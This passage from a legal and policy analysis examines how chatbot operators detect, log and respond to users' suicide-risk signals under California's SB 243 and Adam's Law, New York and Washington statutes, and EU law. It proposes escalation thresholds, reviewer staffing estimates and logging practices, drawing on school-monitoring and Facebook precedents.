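California defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". ChatGPT seems to fit this definition. The law exempts bots used only for productivity or customer service. The day after the Raines sued, the California State Senate (2025) published a letter in which Steve Padilla, the bill's author, wrote that the bill should keep covering "general-purpose models like ChatGPT".

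In its analysis of a later bill, *AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agrees that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, but says SB 243 applies only to platforms that offer more than one chatbot. The statute does refer to platforms where users engage with "companion chatbots", in the plural. But that is a weak reason to exempt ChatGPT, because California's codes usually treat the plural as including the singular, and ChatGPT also offers many customized versions of itself.

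New York's definition is narrower. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that it covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. ChatGPT can remember and discuss personal matters, but OpenAI could deny designing it to simulate a relationship.

This definition may also encourage companies that want to avoid the law's requirements to train their chatbots to ask fewer questions about feelings, including ones that might reveal a crisis.

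Washington's law may reach further. While legislators were debating it, KNKX's *WA lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots* (2026) reported that it would apply to ChatGPT and Gemini. Elsewhere, technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products, according to OPB's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

### What "evidence-based" means

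California's SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Hanson objects that California and several other states with similar wording don't define the phrase. Connecticut's alternative, "clinical best practices and expertise", is hardly clearer. Companies therefore can't tell how many false alarms or missed messages a regulator would accept.

The criticism is fair, but the requirement is more workable than it may seem. The statute requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts, not to predict suicide, and clinicians have well-studied questionnaires for measuring them, such as the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that includes a question about how often a person has recently thought of hurting themselves or being better off dead. A strict court might conclude that a chatbot should ask such questions, since research on classifiers that silently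 score messages is much more limited. A lenient court might accept any classifier with a published test.

The clause is also oddly placed in the law's section on annual reports, so a company could argue that it applies only to the reported figures. But the only figure the company must report is the number of referrals, which doesn't measure suicidal ideation.

### Adam's Law

On September 10, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). Most of its requirements take effect in July 2027.

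Adam's Law removes one reason for companies to avoid learning users' ages. SB 243 required break reminders and other protections for users the operator "knows" are minors, so a company could avoid these duties by not finding out how old its users were. Adam's Law repeals those provisions, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Operators must instead determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, which include a default limit of two hours a day. Few companies would want to impose that on adults, so they have a reason to find out which users are minors.

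The law is less consistent on suicide risk. If an operator "determines" that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The June draft, described in the same Assembly committee's *SB 1119* (2026), would have required the operator to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if the account "shows a substantial risk" of harm. Hundreds of unread flags might have met that test, but they probably don't meet the final one, which requires somebody to reach a conclusion about them.

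Software could arguably "determine" a threat. But the law separately requires a company to warn children that it may contact a parent if the chatbot "detects" signs of risk. The different verbs suggest that legislators saw a determination as more than a detection. If so, a company with no reviewers might never determine anything, which would recreate part of the moderator's dilemma. A prosecutor could still argue that a crisis protocol designed never to reach a conclusion violates the law.

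Determining that a child is in danger can also create evidence. An operator that notifies a parent must preserve records of the relevant conversations for at least three years, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. An operator that offers only the crisis line may avoid this duty unless it learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. A company worried about lawsuits would therefore have a reason to offer only the crisis line.

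Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that found a violation and ignored it could therefore pay three times as much as one that carelessly missed it, but a company that looked for violations and then complied would pay nothing.

### Europe's protection for voluntary investigations

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) addresses the problem Prodigy faced. Under Article 7, a hosting company does not lose its protection from liability for users' illegal content "solely because" it searches for such content voluntarily, in good faith and with care.

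Article 7 protects a company's search for illegal content, but not necessarily what the company does with the results. The company can still be liable if an employee finds an illegal post and leaves it up. This is sensible because it removes the penalty for looking without excusing inaction.

Article 7 would help little in a case like the Raines', however, because the underlying protection, like Section 230, covers only information that users provide. A message telling a chatbot that you want to die is also not illegal content, and deleting it would not help. Article 7 fits ChatGPT better when a user publishes a conversation through a shared link, because OpenAI is then hosting the conversation for other people to read.

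Legislators could write a version for chatbots. It might provide that running a classifier does not by itself give a company knowledge of a user's condition or a duty to protect them. This would be much narrower than the shield Miers and Yeh suggest, because a company could still be liable for its chatbot's replies or for ignoring a conversation its reviewers had read.

### Later improvements as evidence

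A company may worry that a new safeguard will look like an admission that the old product was unsafe. Under section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, a party can't use safety measures taken after an event to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. If a landlord repairs a stair after someone falls, for example, the injured person can't use the repair to prove that the landlord was negligent.

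The California Supreme Court limited the rule in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974). The plaintiff was hurt in a Scout vehicle and blamed the accident on its aluminum gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to a stronger iron, and the court let the jury hear about the change. It held that Section 1151 does not apply to strict liability claims, because those claims don't depend on whether the manufacturer was careless. It also thought that a mass manufacturer would fix a dangerous product anyway to avoid more injuries and lawsuits. The court extended this reasoning to strict liability for failure to warn in *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing Co.* (1984).

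OpenAI began sending alerts to parents five months after Adam's death. Under Section 1151, the Raines could offer the alerts as evidence for their strict liability claims but not to prove negligence, and jurors might struggle to consider them for one claim and ignore them for the other. Section 1151 would protect OpenAI much more if the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product. In federal court, where Joel Gavalas is suing Google, Rule 407 excludes evidence of later safety measures even in claims about a product's design.

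The protection also depends on whether the measure came after the death in question. The alerts came after Adam's death but before Mathias Habib died in April 2026, so Section 1151 doesn't exclude them in the Habib family's case.

The rule may protect repairs better than the investigations that lead to them. In a 1989 case about an air crash in Bali, the Ninth Circuit read the federal rule as covering safety measures but not a report written after the accident. If a California court took the same view, jurors in a negligence case might see OpenAI's study of why its safeguards failed, even if they could not hear about the new safeguard. A company worried about this might fix the problem without writing down what it had learned.

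OpenAI added its alerts despite the *Ault* exception, which is weak evidence that the court was right about manufacturers.

### A privilege for safety reports

Hospitals face a similar problem when they investigate mistakes, because a frank report could help a patient's lawyer. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets them send such reports to approved patient safety organizations, which study errors across many hospitals. The reports are privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain them or use them in court.

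The privilege doesn't cover the original medical records. If a nurse writes in a patient's chart that she gave the wrong dose, the patient can still obtain the chart. If the hospital then analyzes why nurses keep confusing two drugs and sends the analysis to a safety organization, it can keep the analysis confidential.

A similar law could work for chatbots. The conversation, its score and the record of who opened it would remain available to the family, like a medical chart. The developer could later study how many suicidal users the classifier missed and send that study to an independent safety organization under a privilege. OpenAI could then share what it learned with Google or a small developer without having to give the study to every plaintiff.

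The existing Act doesn't protect chatbot developers in general, because it is meant for health care providers. If it were copied for chatbot developers, the Raines could no longer use the study, which might be their best evidence that OpenAI knew its classifier missed many teenagers. Companies would also be tempted to send embarrassing documents to the safety organization just to make them privileged.

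In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the hospital privilege did not cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. A chatbot law could similarly limit the privilege to a company's voluntary research and exclude records the company must keep.

Adam's Law offers less protection than this. It makes a child safety audit confidential once the company submits it to the attorney general, but it doesn't clearly stop a family from requesting the company's own copy in discovery.

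### When a safeguard makes a chatbot a medical device

European law can make better safeguards more expensive. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl et al., 2026) examines a chatbot for people recovering from strokes. Two human-computer interaction researchers outlined different designs, and legal scholars helped them assess each one under the EU's Medical Device Regulation and other laws.

Under the regulation, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose. A chatbot that only collects patients' answers for research is generally not one. But the questionnaire it uses may be the PHQ-9, which asks about self-harm. Nobody expected an immediate response when patients mailed back paper forms, but a chatbot can detect a worrying answer within seconds. Ignoring that answer could look like neglect, and the company might be liable under national law. If the company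 adds a safeguard, however, the chatbot may become a medical device.

Marsfeldt and colleagues conclude that showing every patient a standard hotline message after the question generally doesn't trigger the regulation, but automatically alerting a clinician does. Such alerts probably put the chatbot in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class, so the company needs clinical evidence, a quality management system and audits by an outside body. A chatbot that provides crisis counseling by itself could fall into Class III, the highest. These requirements are serious obstacles, and as of September 2024, none of 1,055 customized health chatbots had approval from regulators in the EU, the United States or Australia.

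The company could also delete the question about self-harm, but that might be negligent because stroke survivors have a higher risk of suicide. The law therefore gives the company an incentive to ask the question and show a hotline number without telling a clinician the answer.

This matters less for ChatGPT, which usually falls outside the regulation because OpenAI doesn't intend it for medical use. The study doesn't assess alerts to a parent or friend, which differ from alerts to a clinician. The researchers acknowledge that regulators could interpret the rules differently. The regulation also requires makers of chatbots that are medical devices to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, so it discourages safeguards mainly at companies trying to stay outside it.

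### Privacy law

A flag suggesting that someone is suicidal is among the most sensitive data a company could hold about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection, and regulators can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide revenue for serious violations. Marsfeldt and colleagues advise developers of health chatbots to obtain users' explicit consent. The regulation also allows companies to process this data to protect someone's life, but only if the person cannot consent, which is rarely true of someone typing to a chatbot.

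The GDPR's rules on health data discourage detection less than one might expect. On the researchers' reading, a company processes health data as soon as it receives a message such as "I had a stroke", whether or not a classifier detects it, so switching off the classifier wouldn't free the company from the GDPR. It would still avoid creating a new and very sensitive record. A long-lasting list of suicidal users would be much harder to justify than a score that the company deletes after showing a hotline number.

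Some American laws also cover what a company infers. Hanson points to Washington's My Health My Data Act, which protects conclusions about a person's health even when an algorithm derives them from other information. The Act generally requires consent unless the company needs the data to provide what the user asked for. That exception may not cover a mental health assessment of someone who asked ChatGPT for help with homework.

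From January 2027, Washington will also require companion chatbots to detect suicidal users. A court would probably let a company do what the newer law specifically requires, but the requirement might not justify keeping the flags for a year or using them to train another model. This gives a cautious company another reason to delete its flags quickly.

Hanson warns that if people in crisis refuse or withdraw consent to the use of their data, developers may have to train classifiers without examples from the users they most need to recognize.

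Adam's Law reduces the conflict by barring companies from selling children's information or using it to target advertising, while allowing them to use it to protect children. It also requires ChatGPT-style memory to be off by default for children, but companies may still use information needed to keep them safe. Other privacy laws could include the same safety exception, ideally with a limit on how long companies keep the data.

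### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers it | Effect on the choice to look |
|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | Offering an AI companion | Rewards reasonable efforts to detect risk |
| SB 243 | Offering companion chatbots; a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Rewards detection, though public referral counts may make careful companies look worse |
| Adam's Law, on age | Offering a companion chatbot | Strongly rewards finding out users' ages |
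| Adam's Law, on suicide threats | The operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent | Mixed, because avoiding a conclusion may avoid the duty |
| Digital Services Act, Article 7 | A voluntary, good-faith search for illegal content | Removes a penalty for looking, but fits chatbots poorly |
| Evidence Code Section 1151 | A safety measure taken after the harm | Protects improvements in negligence claims but not in strict liability claims |
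| Patient Safety Act | A hospital's report to a safety organization | Rewards studying mistakes, but generally not for chatbot companies |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | A medical purpose | Favors a hotline message over an alert to a clinician |
| Health privacy laws | Processing or inferring health data | Makes detection more expensive, and keeping flags more so |

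## How should developers log risk signals and act on them?

New York requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users, and California requires them to have a protocol, but neither law specifies how many flags should prompt human review. Hanson points out that none of the recent state laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation either. Companies have to write these rules themselves, and any rule they choose will reduce users' privacy, take staff time or miss some warnings.

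### Single messages and whole conversations

The simplest design scores each message separately and then discards the score. But as OpenAI acknowledged in April 2026, a message that seems harmless alone can seem worrying as part of a pattern. Scoring whole conversations helps only if the company combines the message scores sensibly. If nine messages score 0.05 and the tenth scores 0.95, the average is 0.14, which is below any likely threshold.

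Averages can also hide the chatbot's failures. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) rated how well OpenAI's models recognized a crisis at each turn of simulated ten-turn conversations. In one, a lonely retiree grew dependent on the chatbot and began to show ambiguous signs of distress. The score for GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, fell from 10.0 at the first turn to 4.0 at the eighth, while the newer GPT-5-mini's stayed at 9.87. In a conversation about suicidal thoughts, GPT-4o caught up only around the ninth or tenth turn, after the user had made the crisis completely explicit.

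A company should also track the chatbot's replies, because if it flags only what users write, it will miss a chatbot that is making things worse. In the simulations for *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), chatbots' worrying behavior tended to increase as conversations went on, although some conversations stayed low-risk and others recovered.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports that when a detector finds a risk factor in one chatbot reply, it is more likely than usual to find the same factor in the next. If the same is true of users' messages, ten flags in one evening are not ten independent warnings. Counting the days with at least one flag, rather than total flags, would partly correct for this.

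Different kinds of signal may be more informative than repeated ones. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) studied students whose schools used monitoring software from the company Bark. It compared 227 students who had a severe alert, for writing about an imminent or recent suicide attempt or self-harm, with 1,135 similar students who did not. It counted how many of eight kinds of earlier alert each student had, such as depression, cyberbullying or profanity. The odds of a severe alert were about 4 times as high for students with one kind as for students with none, 15 times as high for those with three kinds and 79 times as high for those with five or more.

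The last figure is imprecise (the plausible range is 34 to 180), and some of the researchers worked for Bark. The study's outcome was severe alerts that trained reviewers had confirmed, not suicide attempts that a doctor had recorded. If one student in 10,000 would otherwise have a severe alert, a 79-fold increase raises the chance to only about 0.8%. That would justify a closer look at the account, but not a call to the police.

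### A rule that fires on a trend

The Raines allege that slightly more than half of the flags on their son's account scored 0.5 or lower, and that the weekly count rose about tenfold. They give only the first and last weekly rates. The following counts for 19 weeks are invented, but they fit those rates and add up to the alleged total of 377:

2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13, 16, 20, 24, 28, 32, 35, 38, 40, 37, 33, 25

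The table compares four rules for sending this account to a reviewer. It assumes that the alleged 181 scores above 0.5 and 23 scores above 0.9 made up the same share of the flags every week.

| Rule | First alert | Alerts over 19 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Any message above 0.5 | Week 1 or 2 | 181 |
| Any message above 0.9 | About week 5 | 23 |
| At least 10 flags in a week, and at least three times the average of the first four weeks | Week 7 | 13 weekly alerts on one case |
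| At least 10 flags in a week, and at least twice the average of the previous four weeks | Never | 0 |

For this account, the trend rule in the third row is slower than either single-message rule, but it passes over many people who don't need a reviewer. A novelist who draws 15 flags every week for a year would probably set off the 0.5 rule constantly but would never set off the trend rule. The trend rule also gives the reviewer one case with a history, which is easier to judge than 181 separate messages. The 0.9 rule does well here partly because of the assumed timing. If all 23 high scores had come in the last four weeks, it would not have triggered until week 16.

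The fourth rule fails because it compares each week only with the recent past. The count climbs steadily and the average climbs with it, so no week with at least 10 flags reaches double the average of the previous four. To notice a user's slow decline, the company has to compare the account's current activity with its activity months ago, which means keeping sensitive data for longer.

A trend rule misses a crisis that develops in one night, and it can't detect a rise in someone who was already in danger when they opened the account. Alice Carrier allegedly mentioned suicide about twice a month, so she might never have reached ten flags in a week. A company would therefore need a second rule that sends any explicit report of a plan or a recent attempt to a reviewer, regardless of the number of flags.

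The trend rule should also check that the share of flagged messages is rising, not just the count. Adam's account would probably have met this condition, since the Raines' press notice reports a rising share. A new version of the classifier could also cause a false trend by raising everyone's count overnight, so the company would have to rescore old messages or restart its comparison.

### What happens when people overreact to flags

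American schools have for years used similar software, such as Gaggle, which scans what students write on school accounts and alerts staff to signs of self-harm or violence. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts over ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms about homework. They also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

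In another district, apparently that of Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in a year, or about 10% of enrollment, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At an arts school there, it flagged about one in four students. One of them had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counselor in the district defended even the false alarms because they gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know, and a false alarm does fairly little harm if it leads only to a friendly conversation with a counselor.

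Other responses can be much harder on the person flagged. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalization cases, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in serious danger, but the figures don't show how many. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic, and that the examinations don't help with their mental health care.

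In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle, the monitoring software her school used, flagged an offensive joke about killing people. Her parents say in a lawsuit that officers strip-searched her and kept her from speaking to them until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive replied that the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". He has a point, because much of the harm came from a state law that required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left no time to ask what the girl had meant.

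Too much monitoring can also lead to lawsuits. Students in Lawrence sued their district over what they call "drag-net searches and seizures", according to the Lawrence Journal-World. That argument is stronger against a public school than against OpenAI, because constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, not to private companies.

Facebook's suicide prevention program is closer in scale to a chatbot. Its engineers wrote that they combined several classifiers "to maximize recall", which means accepting more false alarms to miss fewer people. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Facebook, 2018), a trained employee reviewed each flagged post, usually offered the user a helpline or a prompt to contact a friend, and called local authorities only if the danger might be imminent. By late 2018, the software was leading to about ten such calls a day, or 3,500 in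 a year, according to *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (MPR News, 2018).

The 3,500 calls are a count of interventions and don't show how many lives were saved. The New York Times reviewed four police reports from the program. In one, a woman had posted that she was walking home and intended to kill herself. She told the officer who found her that she wasn't suicidal, but he said she had to go to a hospital, either voluntarily or in custody. He may have been right, and she may have been afraid to say she was suicidal. Four reports are too few to estimate how often such visits help. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019), Facebook said its efforts weren't perfect, but it had decided to err on the side of getting people help quickly.

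The legal scholar and physician Mason Marks warns that acting on a flag can also cause harm. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), he lists unnecessary confinement, violent encounters with the police and even a higher risk of suicide among the dangers. He also expects people who fear a police visit to speak less openly, according to YR Media's *4 Reasons You Should Care About Facebook’s Suicide Prevention Tool*. This prediction would be hard to test, because a person who stops confiding in a chatbot triggers no flag.

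### Matching the response to the signal

A company can reduce these harms by taking mild steps on weak evidence and intrusive steps only on strong evidence. Let p be the probability that a signal is right, B the good that a step does for someone in danger, and C the harm it does to someone who isn't. The step is worth taking if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose, using invented units, that asking "Are you safe right now?" does 1 unit of good if the risk signal is right and 0.02 units of harm if it is wrong. Asking is then worthwhile if the signal has more than about a 2% chance of being right. If a police visit does 10 units of good when the signal is right and 5 of harm when it is wrong, the signal must be right more than a third of the time. A signal that is right one time in five therefore justifies asking the question but not sending the police. The good that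 a police visit does is also uncertain, because it can hurt people who really are suicidal. If the visit does only 2 units of good, the required probability rises to 71%.

The response should depend on the severity of the danger as well as its certainty. On the clinical scale that Krishnan and colleagues used, a passing reference to suicide calls only for making resources available, while a description of a recent or imminent attempt is a psychiatric emergency. A high score does not measure severity, so it should not trigger the strongest response by itself.

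The following scheme combines the two. A message that describes immediate danger should go straight to a reviewer without waiting for the earlier steps.

| Signal | Step | Cost if the signal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One vague or low-scoring message | The chatbot asks how the user is | A slightly odd question |
| An explicit statement, or the user confirms the risk | Crisis resources, a safety plan and more cautious answers | Irritation, and less help with harmless requests |
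| A rising trend, a plan or a recent attempt | A trained person reads the conversation | A stranger sees private messages |
| The reviewer finds a serious risk | An alert to a parent or chosen contact | A revealed secret, perhaps to someone who makes things worse |
| The reviewer finds an immediate threat to life that nothing milder can address in time | A call to emergency services | A police visit or forced hospitalization |

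*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot, Alongside, that already works in a similar way. If its software detects a possible risk, the chatbot tells the student it is concerned and asks, "did I get that right?" If the student says no, a member of the clinical team reviews the chat within 24 hours. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot gives a standard questionnaire about severity, directs the student to a hotline and helps them write a safety plan. The system also emails and texts school staff.

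Asking the student to confirm a risk is an easy way to make the signal more certain. It also directs clinicians to the cases where the software and the student disagree, which are the hardest to interpret. But 24 hours is a long wait if the student lied, and students may learn to answer "no" to dismiss the question. Once a student confirms, Alongside also alerts staff automatically, without anyone reading the chat first. That may suit a school with a counselor on site, but it would be riskier for a company that knows little about the person receiving the alert. OpenAI, which uses human review, still warns that a message to a trusted contact may not always reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

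### How many reviewers a company would need

OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, 1.35 million of them would need a review. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 112,500 hours a week, the work of about 2,800 full-time reviewers.

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). At the same rate, OpenAI would need 3,750 reviewers. Five minutes per conversation is a guess, and probably too low for one that lasted all night.

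False alarms would raise the number again. The hypothetical classifier that was correct for 43% of the users it flagged would now flag about 4.2 million users a week, enough work for more than 8,700 reviewers.

A general-purpose language model could triage flagged conversations by sorting them by urgency before anyone reads them. If an average flagged conversation is as long as 100 of the Reddit posts that Krishnan and colleagues tested, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to read 4.2 million conversations would cost about $440,000 a week. Paying 8,700 reviewers $1,000 a week each would cost $8.7 million.

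Suppose the model sends 5% of the flagged conversations, or 210,000, to human reviewers. About 440 reviewers could read them. Suppose also that 20,000 of the flagged users are in urgent danger and that the model sends 90% of them to the reviewers, who would then see 18,000 urgent cases. If the same 440 people read the flagged conversations in the order they arrived, they would get through 5% of them and see about 1,000 urgent cases.

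Under triage, users in the remaining 2,000 urgent cases would get only the chatbot's automatic responses, and a family could later ask why their child's conversation never reached a reviewer. The reviewers' job would also be difficult, since only about one in twelve of the conversations they read would be urgent. Krishnan and colleagues warn that indiscriminate flagging causes "alarm fatigue", in which reviewers see so many false alarms that they stop taking alerts seriously. A company could check for this by occasionally giving reviewers an old case whose correct answer it already knows.

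Reviewers also need enough context to understand a flagged message. For *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a collection of Chinese group chats, researchers added the messages before and after each suspicious message until the exchange made sense. A reviewer working live can see only the earlier messages, so an ambiguous case may be worth reopening once later messages arrive.

### What to record

A useful log entry would hold:

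- who wrote the message, the user or the chatbot, and when the system scored it
- the category, the score and the version of the classifier
- the thresholds in force and any rule that the message set off
- what the software did, and how the user responded
- who opened the conversation, and when
- what that person decided, with a reason if they took no action

For the message "I don't think I want to be here any more", the log entry might show an intent score of 0.71 and thresholds of 0.5 for a helpline and 0.8 for human review. It would show that the chatbot displayed a helpline and asked whether the user was safe, and that the user said yes. It would also show that nobody read the conversation because the score and the weekly count were both too low.

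A company can't write a separate explanation for each of millions of flags. When it takes no action on a flag, the reason is usually the rule itself, so it should record why it chose a cutoff of 0.8, what its tests showed and who approved it. Reviewers can record their own explanations for the cases they open. Krishnan and colleagues had a small language model rate each post from 0 to 3 on eight aspects of risk. Those ratings would give a reviewer something more specific to agree or disagree with than a single score.

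The company should also keep some scores that fell just below its thresholds, because missed cases should be much more common there than among unflagged messages in general. Reading unflagged messages at random would find very few. If a classifier catches 90% of suicidal messages and 0.05% of all messages are suicidal, only about one unflagged message in 20,000 is a miss, so a team that read 200 a week would find one roughly every two years. Reviewing scores near the threshold still won't find a suicidal message that the classifier scored at zero.

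### Who can read the log, and for how long

Reviewers need names and conversations, but only for the cases assigned to them. Engineers who tune the classifier can usually work with scores without names. People who sell advertising or set users' prices have no good reason to see any of this data. The system should record each time someone opens it. These access records protect users from curious employees and later establish what the company's staff knew, so a company that wants to avoid creating that evidence has a reason not to keep them.

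Retention is harder, because Hanson is right that detecting risk depends on sensitive data that privacy laws require companies to minimize. As a compromise, a company might delete the scores of individual messages after 30 days, keep weekly counts for six months so that a trend rule can work, and keep reviewed cases for three years. Stolen counts would reveal less than stolen messages, but a list of accounts with rising self-harm flags would still be very damaging. Keeping reviewed cases for three years would cover the two years that California families generally have to sue over a death, and it would match the minimum in Adam's Law for cases where an operator notifies a parent. Once the company can foresee a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting relevant records regardless of this schedule.

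OpenAI says mental health experts advised it on when to create its safety summaries and how long ChatGPT should consider them, but it doesn't give the period. Publishing the period would let users decide what to confide, and would make it harder for OpenAI to shorten it quietly after a lawsuit.

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight as safety measures for high-risk systems, as Marsfeldt and colleagues explain. Most chatbots fall into a lower-risk category that only requires telling users they are talking to an AI, so the stricter rules are more a model for ChatGPT than a requirement.

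### Recording a decision to do nothing

Suppose three companies each have a user whose messages are flagged 60 times in a month and who later dies by suicide. The first company kept no record of the flags or scores. The second company's log shows that a reviewer read the last 50 messages, saw that the user was writing a play, and confirmed that the chatbot had asked whether the user was safe. The reviewer closed the case with a note to look again in a week. The third company's log contains only the 60 flags.

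The second company probably has the best defense to a negligence claim, even though its reviewer was wrong. Jurors must decide whether the company acted reasonably on what it knew at the time, and the note records what it knew and why it waited. Without the note, jurors would read the conversation knowing how it ended, and the reviewer would have to remember one case among thousands. If reviewers routinely write such notes as they work, California's hearsay exception for business records may also help the company use them as evidence.

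Once a reviewer has read the messages, however, the company can hardly deny actual knowledge of their contents. If the reviewer skimmed two of them and wrote "low risk", the family has proof that somebody looked and was careless. Copying a stock phrase into 10,000 entries would be little better than leaving them blank.

The first company avoids creating that evidence, but it can't show that it considered the danger, and the family can still argue that the company should have been looking for it.

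The third company is in the worst position. It can't say that detection was impractical, because it was already detecting risk, and the family can use its records as a dated list of warnings that it ignored without explanation. If senior managers knew that nobody read the list, the family may also have some basis for seeking punitive damages. The company has also stored its users' private disclosures without helping any of them. If it can afford to review only 500 cases a week, it would do better to choose them carefully, record how it chose them, and give everyone else a good automatic response.
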